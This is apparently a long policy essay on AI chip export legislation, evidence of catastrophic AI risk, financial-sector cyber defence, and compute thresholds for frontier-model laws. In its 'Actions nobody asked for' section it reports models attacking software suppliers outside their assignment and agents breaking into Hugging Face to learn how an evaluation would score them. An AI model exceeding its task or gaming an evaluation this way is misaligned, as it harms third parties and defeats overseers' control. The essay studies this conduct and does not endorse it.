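The 30-day review in the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025) copies the procedure for foreign arms sales. A resolution to block a license would get faster treatment in both chambers, but the president could veto it. Members of Congress have introduced about 300 such resolutions against arms sales since 1976, and none has stopped a sale. Khawam thinks the real influence comes earlier, when a senior committee member can put an informal hold on a sale and the State Department usually waits. The chip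 bill does not create such a hold, so Congress would have to develop a similar custom with the Commerce Department.

### The other three bills

Under the Chip Security Act, Commerce would require exported AI chips to have some means of tracking their location or monitoring inventory. Chipmakers would also have to tell the government if they suspected that chips had reached a prohibited user. A company could no longer stop selling to a suspicious customer, as Nvidia did with Megaspeed, without also reporting its suspicions.

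The MATCH Act would further restrict China's access to the machines that make chips. China cannot buy ASML's most advanced scanners, but its factories use older ones to make AI chips more slowly and with more defects. American officials would first negotiate with allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to restrict more equipment, then impose American controls on foreign companies. Washington can do this because many foreign machines contain American parts or technology, though allies resent it. Negotiators have softened the bill's ban on repairing restricted machines in China, so companies would instead need American permission. ASML expects about a fifth of its revenue this year to come from China.

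The House has separately passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let Commerce require a license for renting out computing power if the use could seriously threaten national security. The bill would give Commerce clearer legal authority and cover the rental itself, whereas the November rule works through the chips in a data center. The AI OVERWATCH Act now has its own remote access provisions, so part of the idea may become law even if negotiators leave out the Remote Access Security Act.

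The Chinese embassy condemned the three bills in July (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Trump supports keeping Blackwell chips from China but has not endorsed the package, and administration officials usually lobby for changes at this stage. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told Marketplace that Trump would have to sign almost anything in a bill that funds the military (*The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales*). Even if Congress passes the measures, Commerce could enforce them halfheartedly, and both parties say the export control agency has too few experts.

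### Checking where a chip is

One way to track a chip is to time its replies to a server at a known location. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip. The server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with the key, and the server measures how long the answer takes. Light travels about 200 km per millisecond in optical fiber, so if the answer comes back in 10 milliseconds, the round trip is at most about 2,000 km and the chip is within about 1,000 km. It is probably much closer, because cables bend and network equipment adds delay.

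This would work well in Singapore. The Chinese island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 km away and the mainland is farther, so a chip in China would need about 20 milliseconds to answer over fiber. A noticeably faster reply would show that the chip had not gone there. Hanoi is harder because it is only about 150 km from the Chinese border. A reply would have to arrive within about 1.5 milliseconds to rule out China, which leaves little room for ordinary network delays. Radio and satellite signals also travel up to 50% faster than light in fiber, so a careful inspector would take a 10-millisecond reply to mean that the chip is within 1,500 km.

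A fast reply is good evidence that a chip is nearby, but a slow one proves little, since a busy network can delay an honest operator's answer. A chip that a smuggler has disconnected won't reply. Officials would have to treat a missing reply as a reason to visit, and have enough staff to do so. Someone with a good laboratory might also extract the key from a chip and answer from a cheap device in Singapore while the chip was in Shanghai. Older chips without a suitable key may never be able to take part in these checks.

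Even a perfect location check would not detect remote access. A Chinese company could rent a chip in Malaysia and train a model on it without the chip ever leaving its approved building. Officials would need to know who rents the chip, so supporters also want the rules on remote access.

Nvidia objected on security grounds. In August 2025, after Chinese regulators had questioned the company about supposed tracking and shutdown features in the H20, its chief security officer wrote that building backdoors and kill switches into chips would be a gift to hackers. That argument is strong against a remote off switch, which an attacker could use on an American hospital's servers, but weaker against a location check, which only has to respond to a query. Still, any extra code can contain flaws, and Chinese customers might prefer a chip that the US government cannot track.

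The Semiconductor Industry Association called the required mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026). Then, on 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require certain cloud providers outside the United States to use its tracking software, Fleet Intelligence. It also signaled that it might support limits on exports to American adversaries. The tracking requirement makes it hard to argue that tracking cannot be done, although software for cooperative customers does not have to withstand a determined smuggler.

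NDTV Profit's *Under Oath, Jensen Huang Says He Believes Nvidia Chips Are Being Smuggled* reported that Huang told senators no company could stop smuggling alone. He probably meant this as a defense, but it is also a reasonable argument for requiring every chipmaker to track its products. When Huang agreed that the best chips should go to American companies, Jim Banks, the Indiana Republican who had sponsored the GAIN AI Act, reminded him that Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against the bill.

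### Huawei and the lost sales

Nvidia's best argument is that if Chinese companies cannot buy its chips, they have to buy Huawei's. Huawei can then use the money to improve its chips, and programmers will write software for them. After that, Nvidia may not win the customers back even if Washington lifts the controls, and Huawei could start selling the same chips and software to other countries.

The former congressman writing in Townhall compares this to 1998, when he voted for a defense bill that put commercial satellites under the export rules for weapons. European companies responded with satellites that had no American parts, which they could export without US approval. He also notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier.

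This growth is what we would expect if Nvidia is right, but the chip count overstates Huawei's strength. Khawam's figures imply that all of China's factories together would make the equivalent of about 450,000 H200s in 2026. At its first-half pace, Huawei alone would ship more than 1.1 million chips that year. If both figures are right, the average Huawei chip does at most about 40% of the work of an H200. But the forecast of China's output may have been too low.

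For now, Huawei seems to lack factory capacity rather than customers, since Chinese developers want far more chips than domestic factories can make. It might still sell nearly every chip it could produce if Nvidia returned to China, so a protected market may not help it much yet. Nvidia's argument that a protected market helps Huawei is stronger over several years, because a company with guaranteed buyers can charge more and invest the profits in new factories. The MATCH Act is meant to keep those factories from getting the equipment they need, so it addresses this argument better than a ban on selling chips does. The satellite rules had no equivalent, because European manufacturers could already make most of what they needed.

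Beijing itself has also protected Huawei's market. It discouraged Chinese companies from buying the H20 when Washington allowed sales, and has reportedly made them buy Chinese chips along with imported ones. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who wants to prohibit all AI chip sales to China, thinks Beijing's reluctance is a negotiating tactic to get better chips. Either way, Washington cannot assume that allowing sales will be enough to keep Chinese companies buying from Nvidia.

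Nvidia can bear the loss of revenue from China. It earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in China and the surrounding region in the three months to October, a small part of its total sales, and has told investors to expect no revenue from China. Supporters of sales say that such revenue pays for the research that keeps American companies ahead. But if TSMC's factories are full, Nvidia loses less than the full value of those sales, because it can use the same capacity to make chips for other customers. The July version of the AI OVERWATCH Act would therefore require the Commerce Department to certify that sales to China do not reduce the supply for Americans.

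The April version would also have required the administration to tell Congress whether China would cut back its own chip production if it could buy American chips. Wei Shaojun, vice chairman of China's semiconductor industry association, had already told state media in January that even if China bought Nvidia's chips, "our determination to pursue independent innovation will remain unwavering", and that the purpose of importing them was to catch up.

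## How strong the evidence of catastrophic and systemic risk is

Audits, emergency halts and chip controls all have downsides, so whether they are worthwhile depends largely on how likely frontier AI is to cause a disaster. The evidence is much stronger for some dangers than for others. Some people think none of it justifies making catastrophe the top priority.

### The doubters

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, made the best-known case for doubt in April 2025. They view AI as a "normal" technology, like electricity, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *AI Normal Technology* (2025). They mean that its effects will arrive slowly enough for people to stay in control, not that the effects will be small, since *AI as Normal Technology* also counts the internet as normal.

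*AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides by Narayanan, separates invention, innovation and diffusion. A new language model is an invention, a code editor built on it is an innovation, and diffusion happens when people change how they work. Model evaluations measure only invention. Factories took about forty years to benefit fully from electric motors because owners had to rebuild them around the motors. Similarly, knowing that a model passes a medical exam doesn't help much in predicting when hospitals will depend on it.

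Narayanan and Kapoor think a badly aligned system could cause a catastrophe only if someone gave it a lot of power before it had proved itself in less important jobs, which companies and regulators would usually refuse to do. On misuse, they point out that a request for a persuasive email doesn't reveal to the model whether the email is for marketing or fraud, so the email filter is a better place to stop the fraud. They therefore want "resilience as the overarching approach to catastrophic risks", according to a summary quoted in jonathanstephens.us' *AI as Normal Technology*. They also think restricting powerful models to a few companies would create single points of failure.

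The argument about diffusion is convincing for hospitals but less so for criminals, who can use a model the day it comes out without going through procurement. Defenders can use it that day too, but a utility may need months to test and install a repair. The forum essay *AI Is Not Normal Technology* suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor's paper remains popular mainly because people would like it to be true, which may be right but doesn't show that the paper is wrong.

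People who doubt that language models will lead to superintelligence can still favor strict regulation. Gary Marcus, one such skeptic, asked senators in 2023 for a review of AI like the one for medicines. That year he said he worried more about "mediocre AI", meaning unreliable systems that companies deploy widely anyway. In September 2026 he still disputed that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's best model, had reached general intelligence.

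Consumer, labor and civil-rights groups want Congress to start by protecting people AI is already hurting. In May 2025 a federal judge in California let job applicants over 40 pursue a nationwide age-discrimination case over Workday's application-screening software. The AI Civil Rights Act, which Senator Ed Markey introduced in 2024 with the support of civil-rights lawyers, would require independent audits of algorithms used in decisions about jobs, housing and credit. The AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, wants workers to have a say in how employers use AI. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument does not extend to laws on present harms such as deepfakes and lost jobs, according to Jotwell, a journal of legal reviews.

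These groups have an advantage in evidence because they can name the victims. Someone worried about catastrophe might reply that a 1% yearly chance of a million deaths amounts to 10,000 expected deaths a year, which would outweigh most present harms. But nobody can measure that 1% directly, so the argument depends on what tests and incidents show about each danger.

### Cyberattacks

The evidence is strongest for hacking, partly because researchers can build a fake network and test whether a model can take it over. The UK government's AI Security Institute built one called "The Last Ones", in which an attacker needs 32 steps to get from a first look at a corporate network to full control. The institute estimates that this would take a person 20 hours. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview, the model that alarmed the Treasury in April,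 was the first model to complete all 32 steps, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

The AI Security Institute found that a later version of Mythos Preview finished the first range in 6 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, chance alone would produce a gap that large between the two versions more than a third of the time. However, the later version also finished a second range, built around industrial control systems, in 3 of 10 attempts, while the earlier version had never finished it. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the first range in 3 of 10 attempts, so a second company soon had roughly the ability that Anthropic had kept off the market.

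A modest gain in a model's reliability can look like a sudden jump in danger, partly because small improvements compound over the many steps of a long attack. If every step had the same chance of success and a single failure ended the attempt, a model with about a 96% chance of success on each step would complete a 32-step attack in 30% of attempts. At a little over 98% per step, it would complete the attack in 60% of attempts.

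The institute cautions that the ranges have no defenders trying to stop the attack, that the model is not penalized for setting off alarms, and that it starts with access to the network. The institute concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended companies once it has access, but cannot say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The test network is a much easier target than a large bank, but probably not much easier than many clinics and local utilities.

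Tests on real software are consistent with these results. Pape's *IMF calls Mythos a systemic risk* reports that, according to Mozilla, Mythos found 271 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in a single evaluation run. An earlier collaboration using Claude Opus 4.6 had found 22. The comparison is rough because the two projects may have differed in effort and in the seriousness of the flaws they found. Mozilla could also fix the flaws once it knew about them, so this is evidence of such models' defensive value as well as their danger.

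Developers have reached similar conclusions about their own models. OpenAI rates dangerous abilities as "High" or "Critical". Its Critical level for hacking covers a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. In February 2026, OpenAI treated a model as High for the first time, as a precaution. On 1 September, it classified GPT-6 Astra as its first Critical model.

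OpenAI wrote that definition and judged the model itself, and a frightening label can be good advertising. But the label also has a downside for OpenAI, which limited Astra's full hacking abilities to a small group. The British results come from an institute with nothing to sell, and they support the same conclusion. Together, this evidence makes it hard to doubt that the best models can carry out serious attacks, though it is much less clear how much damage they would do against people defending themselves.

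### Biological weapons

The best experiment in biology found weaker evidence of risk than many people expected. Hong and colleagues published a randomized trial in February 2026 for which, during the summer of 2025, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that together represented steps in making a virus. One group could use AI models of that time, while the other had only the internet.

Four of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the set of tasks, compared with five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%), a difference that is nowhere near statistically significant. The trial is the only one of its kind to test novices in a real laboratory instead of asking a model exam questions. It suggests that a model with extensive knowledge of biology does not necessarily make a beginner competent at lab work.

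But so few people finished that the trial could not rule out a substantial effect. By a rough calculation, its results are consistent with AI lowering the completion rate by nine percentage points or raising it by six, which would nearly double it. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The difference was clearest in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3% of the control group, but even there it narrowly missed the usual standard for significance. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

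The models were also a year older than the ones Washington is now arguing about. Anthropic wrote in its June 2026 safety report, the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons.

These findings are compatible, because Hong and colleagues studied beginners, while Anthropic described groups that already have money and expertise. A model may save a trained team months of reading and still fail to teach a novice to use a pipette. However, Anthropic's finding rests on its own judgment of what the model can do, and nobody can ethically run the experiment that would settle it. There are also far fewer well-resourced groups than novices. The evidence doesn't establish that an attack has become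 likely, but I think it justifies keeping safeguards on these models even if an attack is very unlikely.

### Actions nobody asked for

Evidence about loss of control comes mainly from tests in which models did things outside their instructions. In September the AI Security Institute reported on a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's hacking filters switched off. In a simulation, the model completed an attack on software suppliers that was outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol.

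The figures count completed attacks, so the newer model may have scored higher because it was better at hacking, not because it was more inclined to misbehave. They also come from a hacking test with the filters off, so we can't infer from them how often the model would do this in ordinary use. But even a much lower rate could matter. If the rate were a thousandth of the test figure and customers gave the model a million long tasks a day, the model would complete nearly 300 such attacks daily.

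The attack on Hugging Face in July showed that this can happen outside a simulation. Skeptics can point out that the attack had a narrow purpose and was not an attempt to take over anything. METR, one of the groups that investigated, concluded that the agents acted mainly to find out how the evaluation would score them. According to The Western Journal's *AI-Powered Cyber Attacks Could Soon Devastate the Banking System*, Hugging Face said the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets apparently connected to hacking tests.

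People worried about catastrophe find the narrow purpose less reassuring, because agents that will break into another company for a test score may do worse for a goal that matters more. Narayanan and Kapoor also assume that developers will take ordinary precautions, such as isolating a system they don't yet trust, but OpenAI's isolation failed. Still, better isolation and monitoring might prevent a repeat. To cause a catastrophe on its own, a model would have to get past much more, including people who had noticed and were trying to switch it off. The tests provide good evidence of unwanted behavior but little evidence about whether it would continue when people tried to stop it.

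### How one failure could reach many institutions

Systemic risk depends less on how dangerous a model is than on how many institutions would fail together. Suppose 1,000 banks each have a 1% chance of an outage each day. If the outages are independent, about ten banks will be down on a typical day, and customers can mostly go elsewhere. If all 1,000 banks rely on one supplier with a 1% chance of failing, the average is still ten a day, but every bank goes down on one day in a hundred, a difference that checking each bank separately would miss.

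Common software creates this kind of dependence, as do cloud services and payment systems. The faulty CrowdStrike update in 2024 showed this, although AI was not involved. Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues (2026) say in *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, an International Monetary Fund note, that entirely new kinds of attack are not the core concern. Andrew Bailey, who chairs the Financial Stability Board, an international body of regulators, made a related argument to G20 finance ministers in August. AI can change the speed, scale and cost of an attack, according to The Next Web's *AI-driven cyber attacks are now the top risk to the financial system*. If finding flaws costs little, attackers can afford to search obscure software that thousands of institutions share.

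The IMF's managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, warned in June that AI like Mythos "can be used to destroy the financial system", as The Next Web (2026) reported. No published test comes close to showing that. The British ranges each involve one small network, but destroying the financial system would require defeating many defended networks and their backups at the same time.

Relying on a few AI models could also make institutions behave alike. CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* reports that Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr warned on 16 November that trading models might move as a herd and disrupt markets. He was also concerned about AI agents that manage people's savings. If thousands of agents detect the same sign of trouble, they could empty a bank in minutes. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, customers used phones and computers to withdraw $42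 billion in a day, so fast digital bank runs are already possible, though AI agents have not yet caused one.

The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, says AI agents should not yet have access to accounts because fraudsters can trick them, according to FedScoop's *Treasury nominee noncommittal on responsibility for rogue AI agents in accounts*. That is a sensible precaution, though banks also benefit when customers leave their savings where they are. The Financial Stability Board has also become more cautious. In July it advised financial institutions to treat AI as "synthetic employees", but it has since withdrawn that advice and now says that agents do not reason like humans, according to PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026).

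Because power grids are physically connected, a failure in one place can spread to others. In August 2003, a software fault silenced the alarms in an Ohio utility's control room, so operators did not notice that lines were failing, and about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. In 2015, hackers cut electricity to more than 200,000 Ukrainians for several hours, until workers restored it by hand. Results from the British institute's industrial range suggest that models are learning some of the skills such an attack requires, but the range is a single simulation without defenders. Utilities also use many different kinds of equipment, which makes it harder for an attacker to black out a whole country than a single region.

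Repairs can also cause failures. Bailey warned in the letter that faster patching could create new problems if institutions could not test the changes safely. In November, customers of Wells Fargo, Bank of America, Chase and other banks reported outages. Phillips (2026), in *Bessent Downplays Bank Outage Fears*, reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent compared the patching to a vaccine that leaves your arm sore. His explanation is plausible but convenient, because it presents an outage as a sign of good preparation. It also doesn't explain every failure that month. Microsoft blamed a long outage partly on a months-old glitch, and a router failure led to a nationwide flight halt that affected about a million passengers.

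### What the financial regulators have done

The Financial Stability Oversight Council, which Congress created to watch for such threats, has moved slowly. According to PYMNTS's *Financial Stability Council Trains Its Lens on Cyberattacks and AI*, the council said in its last annual report before Mythos that cyber risk was a credible way for trouble to spread, but that incidents had not yet seriously disrupted financial stability. In July the council heard about its AI working group and four roundtables with industry, but the only vote recorded in the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meeting on July 15, 2026* (2026) was to approve previous minutes.

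The Financial Stability Oversight Council met again on 29 September, the day Trump and the AI companies signed their accord. Staff told members that the financial system remained resilient. *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026) lists presentations on household finances, fraud and simpler bank rules, but none devoted to AI. Bessent chairs the council, so the lack of an AI presentation probably doesn't mean he was unconcerned. He seems to have preferred working through the Treasury and directly with the banks.

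Bank supervisors have mostly issued warnings and guidance. According to PYMNTS's *ECB Governor Sounds Warnings on AI and Stablecoins* (2026), the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, said in the spring that AI was "significantly transforming the cyberthreat landscape". In November it released a framework for supervising how banks use AI. At a House hearing in early December, Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, said the Fed was working closely with the industry to find and patch flaws. FedScoop's *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate* also reports that Maxine Waters, the committee's senior Democrat, doubted that regulators were taking the threat seriously.

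In the Fed's November report on financial stability, 87% of the people surveyed named AI as a significant risk to the financial system, up from 50% in May (Schroeder, 2026, *AI rockets to top of worries about financial system*). The figure shows how many people are worried, not how likely they think a crisis is. Many of them were worried about money, and only 43% named cyberattacks specifically.

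Another concern was debt. Companies had issued $680 billion of debt for advanced computing by October, about five times the total for all of 2023. Guarantees, leases and other obligations could bring their exposure above $3 trillion. In January, a letter to Bessent published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) had warned that AI companies were borrowing through complex and opaque markets. At their October meeting, almost all the Fed's policymakers discussed the risk of disappointing returns on AI, although staff still called the financial system resilient, according to The Business Times' *Federal Reserve policymakers concerned about financial system risks, minutes show*.

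This is a systemic risk in the ordinary financial sense, and it is better documented than most of the others, but making models safer would not remove it. A perfectly safe model that earned too little could still leave its developer's lenders with large losses. Slowing frontier development might even bring those losses sooner if investors had counted on rapid growth. Senators should probably consider this before citing the Fed's 87% in support of a pause.

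### Why the Treasury runs the vulnerability clearinghouse

The government's main new defense is Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software flaws. Trump ordered its creation in June. A clause quoted in Paul Hastings' *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI-Driven Cybersecurity Vulnerability Clearinghouse* required the Treasury secretary to set it up within 30 days, in consultation with the national cyber director, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). CISA might seem a more natural choice to run it, because it already coordinates software repairs across the economy.

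The choice probably had a good deal to do with who pushed for action. Mueller reported that Bessent, already alarmed by banks' warnings about payment systems, helped shape the order. *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues, 2026) describes a turf clash in May, when Bessent thought a top White House cyber official was moving too slowly. Banks also have more experience with cyberattacks than most industries. FedScoop's *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs* reports that he told the House in September that the Treasury's mandate was with the financial sector and that it had tried to pass on what it learned there through Gold Eagle.

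Without coordination, ten companies might use AI to find the same flaw and report it ten times, leaving the software's few maintainers to sort through the reports. Gold Eagle collects the reports, removes duplicates and checks that the flaws are real. Engineers from industry and government then decide which flaws to fix first and how to fix them without disrupting the companies that install the repairs. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* says that officials were still working out how to share the details without leaking them. The White House (2026) said in July that the system was already taking in reports.

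Gold Eagle is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor mean by resilience, and it would help even if the attacker used a foreign model beyond the reach of American law. But it depends on companies voluntarily disclosing their security problems. In *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026), a lawyer warned that a bank that reports a flaw could expose itself to regulators or lawsuits. According to GovCIO Media's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*, Gold Eagle's success also depends on whether industry trusts it. In July an official said the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" if Congress let a 2015 law on sharing cyber information expire in September.

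Secrecy is another difficulty, because a list of serious unfixed flaws would be very valuable to an attacker. Consumer Finance Monitor's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse* (2026) noted at the launch that officials had not explained how they would protect such information. In late November an intruder got into some systems at the Treasury's own financial crimes bureau. Nothing connects that breach to Gold Eagle, but it may make banks less willing to share information.

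### Findings that should change minds

Skeptics should already take the hacking results seriously, especially the second range and the flaws in Firefox. Stronger evidence would be a model taking over a network while capable defenders try to stop it. The AI Security Institute plans to build ranges with active monitoring and real-time responses. If models do nearly as well there as they did on the undefended networks, it will be much harder to argue that ordinary security can keep up.

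Someone who expects catastrophe should give the same weight to failure on those ranges. They should also be somewhat reassured if Gold Eagle and the banks fix flaws faster than AI finds them, and if capable models stay widely available for another year or two without a major attack. A few quiet months would mean less, since attackers may need time to learn to use the models or may already be inside systems undetected.

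In biology, a larger trial with current models could change the views of skeptics or alarmists. If about 6.6% of people complete the tasks without AI, researchers would need roughly 640 participants, four times as many as Hong and colleagues had, to have a good chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. A clear doubling should worry skeptics, while finding no benefit should lower alarmists' estimates of the danger from amateurs, though it would be weak evidence about trained teams. A smaller trial could be informative if it used easier tasks that more people could finish.

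The two sides are least likely to agree on what would count as evidence about loss of control. Skeptics could reasonably become more concerned if models repeatedly escaped from developers that had fixed their known security problems, or if a model kept operating for weeks while people tried to shut it down. Alarmists could become less concerned if unrequested actions became rarer as models grew more capable, including in ordinary use where the models had no sign of being tested. Some alarmists would still worry that a sufficiently capable system was hiding its intentions, which good test results can't fully rule out.

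## Which systems a law should cover

The evidence on hacking and loss of control comes from tests of particular models, but lawmakers have to specify in advance which models and companies a law covers. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, industry and government mostly agree that the most advanced systems should be a distinct legal category. They disagree about how to define it. Lawmakers can base the definition on the computing power used to train a model, the size of the company that built it, or what the model can do. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes the choice as a compromise between what ought to attract scrutiny and what officials can measure.

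### Counting the operations

A common approximation for training compute is C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. Processing each token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 400 billion parameters on 40 trillion tokens. That takes 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13), or 9.6 × 10^25 operations, 4% short of the 10^26 threshold. The developer then uses another 5 × 10^24 operations on reinforcement learning to improve the model's reasoning. The total is 1.01 × 10^26, so whether the model exceeds the threshold depends on whether the law counts the later training.

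Biden's Executive Order 14110 did not say whether compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning counts toward its threshold, which *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) treats as a gap. California's SB 53, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, counts that compute, as do Utah's HB 286 and the July version of the FRONTIER Act. A model that passes their compute thresholds only when later training is included would therefore be a frontier model under all three.

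The EU AI Act's explanatory notes also include the computation used to generate synthetic data, meaning training text written by another model. Writing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so a 400-billion-parameter model that wrote 10 trillion tokens for the developer would add about 8 × 10^24 operations. That would be enough to put the example over 10^26 without any reinforcement learning. The three American texts do not mention synthetic data.

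Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, also point out that training runs often fail and restart from an earlier point. If the developer had to repeat 5% of the run, counting the repeated work would again put the model over the threshold. They worry that states will answer such questions differently and that companies will choose whichever counting method keeps them below the threshold.

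The worry about exactly how to count training compute seems a little overdone. Heim and Koessler (2024) point out in *Training Compute Thresholds* that the largest training runs had been growing about fourfold each year. A company that stays just below a compute threshold with one model will therefore probably cross it with the next.

### How 10^26 spread

In October 2023, Biden adopted a threshold of 10^26 operations, five times the roughly 2 × 10^25 that Epoch AI estimates it took to train GPT-4. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that no research had found models to be especially dangerous above 10^26. Supporters of the threshold meant it as a rough way to pick out the generation of models after GPT-4.

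Legislators kept reusing the 10^26 threshold. California's vetoed SB 1047 added a cost test of more than $100 million in computing power for training. SB 53 dropped the cost test in 2025 but kept 10^26. In January 2026 Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, used the threshold in a substitute version of HB 286, the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), which exempted universities' academic research. That bill died in the state senate after the White House opposed it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The FRONTIER Act adopted the same figure in July.

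Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 operations, or 25 times as many as GPT-4. No comparable estimates exist for the leading closed models of 2026, because their developers do not publish the numbers that the formula needs. It is a reasonable guess that GPT-6 Astra exceeds the threshold, but outsiders cannot do the calculation.

A fixed threshold also covers more models every year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 81 models above 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 165 above the EU's threshold of 10^25. Officials might then spend much of their time on models that are no longer near the frontier.

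The July bill, as published by the U.S. House of Representatives, would let the under secretary for AI security raise the threshold but not lower it, and would require a review at least every two years. If officials concluded that developers could now build a dangerous model with 3 × 10^25 operations, they would have to ask Congress to change the law. The 2025 Senate bill on risk evaluation would have allowed changes in either direction, but more slowly, because Congress would have to approve any new definition the energy secretary proposed, Biometric Update reported. Lori Trahan's revision may change the July bill's rule.

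### Compute as a first filter

The best argument for using compute is that a developer knows how much a model will need before training starts. Heim and Koessler note that companies plan large runs carefully because they are so expensive, so they can also arrange security for the weights in advance. Compute also takes little effort to calculate, and a cloud company can check roughly how much a customer used without seeing the model's design or data.

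A compute threshold also excludes most small developers, because using that much compute is expensive. Heim and Koessler estimate that 10^26 operations cost about $70 million. Their estimate leaves out staff and uses a chip rental price they admit is optimistic. If they were right, SB 1047 would not have covered a model just over 10^26, because it cost less than $100 million. They also cite research showing that the computing power a dollar buys doubles roughly every two years, so the threshold will gradually stop protecting small companies.

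They do not claim that compute measures danger. More compute usually makes a model better at predicting text, better prediction usually brings more abilities, and a more capable model can usually do more harm. But each link is loose. If each had a correlation of 0.8 and nothing else connected compute to risk, the correlation between compute and risk would be only about 0.5.

Heim and Koessler therefore want compute to determine which developers must notify officials and test their models, and the test results to determine most of the safeguards. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) similarly advises against basing high-stakes decisions directly on compute. The FRONTIER Act mostly follows this approach. Crossing 10^26 brings reporting duties, while an order to halt a model requires a finding about the danger it poses.

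Some of Heim and Koessler's advice is now outdated, though. They recommended counting only the compute used in the main training run, partly because fine-tuning usually added about 1%. By 2025, Ball and Ramakrishnan were citing industry estimates that later training took 10% to 20% of total compute, so American legislators were probably right to count it.

### Small models and long reasoning

Sara Hooker, who then led the research arm of the AI company Cohere, made the best-known case against compute thresholds in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing". In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. Ball and Ramakrishnan say the smaller o1-mini almost certainly fell below 10^26, yet it outperformed many frontier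 models at coding and math.

Training thresholds don't count the compute a model uses to reason when someone runs it. The 400-billion-parameter model needs about 8 × 10^14 operations to write a 1,000-token answer. If it reasons for a million tokens first, it needs about 8 × 10^17 and may solve a much harder problem, but its training compute is the same. A model can also achieve more through repeated attempts, without further training. If it has a 5% chance of breaking into a server on each independent attempt, it has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts.

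*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compared the American, EU and British approaches and found that none attaches a duty to the computing a model uses when it answers. Ansari suggests that an ability requiring 10^26 training operations in a model that answers immediately might require only 10^24 in one that reasons longer or tries repeatedly. That hundredfold difference is an illustration, and the real one will vary by task.

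A developer can also train a smaller model on a large model's answers, which is called distillation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the smaller model may have comparable abilities but stay below the threshold. Better algorithms have the same effect over time. In the theoretical model in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025), the returns from extra compute diminish, so developers with small budgets eventually come close to the leaders.

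The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its V3 model, released with open weights in December 2024, had 671 billion parameters but used only 37 billion of them for each token. The formula should use the smaller number, which, with 14.8 trillion tokens of training data, gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of the American threshold. The next month DeepSeek released R1, a model it had built from V3 with reinforcement learning. R1 roughly matched o1 on math and coding tests.

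Dean Ball had earlier complained, in Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, that thresholds encourage developers to use less compute. They do, but companies already have a strong financial reason to use less. Halving the cost of a $70 million run saves $35 million, which is probably far more than it costs to publish a safety report.

The objections are strong against using a threshold to find every dangerous model, but weaker against using it to find the first one, because a company with more chips can apply the same methods to a larger model. Ansari also considers training thresholds useful for initial screening. A year or two after that first model, however, smaller developers can build one just as capable without exceeding the threshold.

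### Regulating the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating large AI companies instead of particular models. Their sample rule covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous year or plans to spend that much in the current year. Ball co-wrote the proposal before joining the White House science office.

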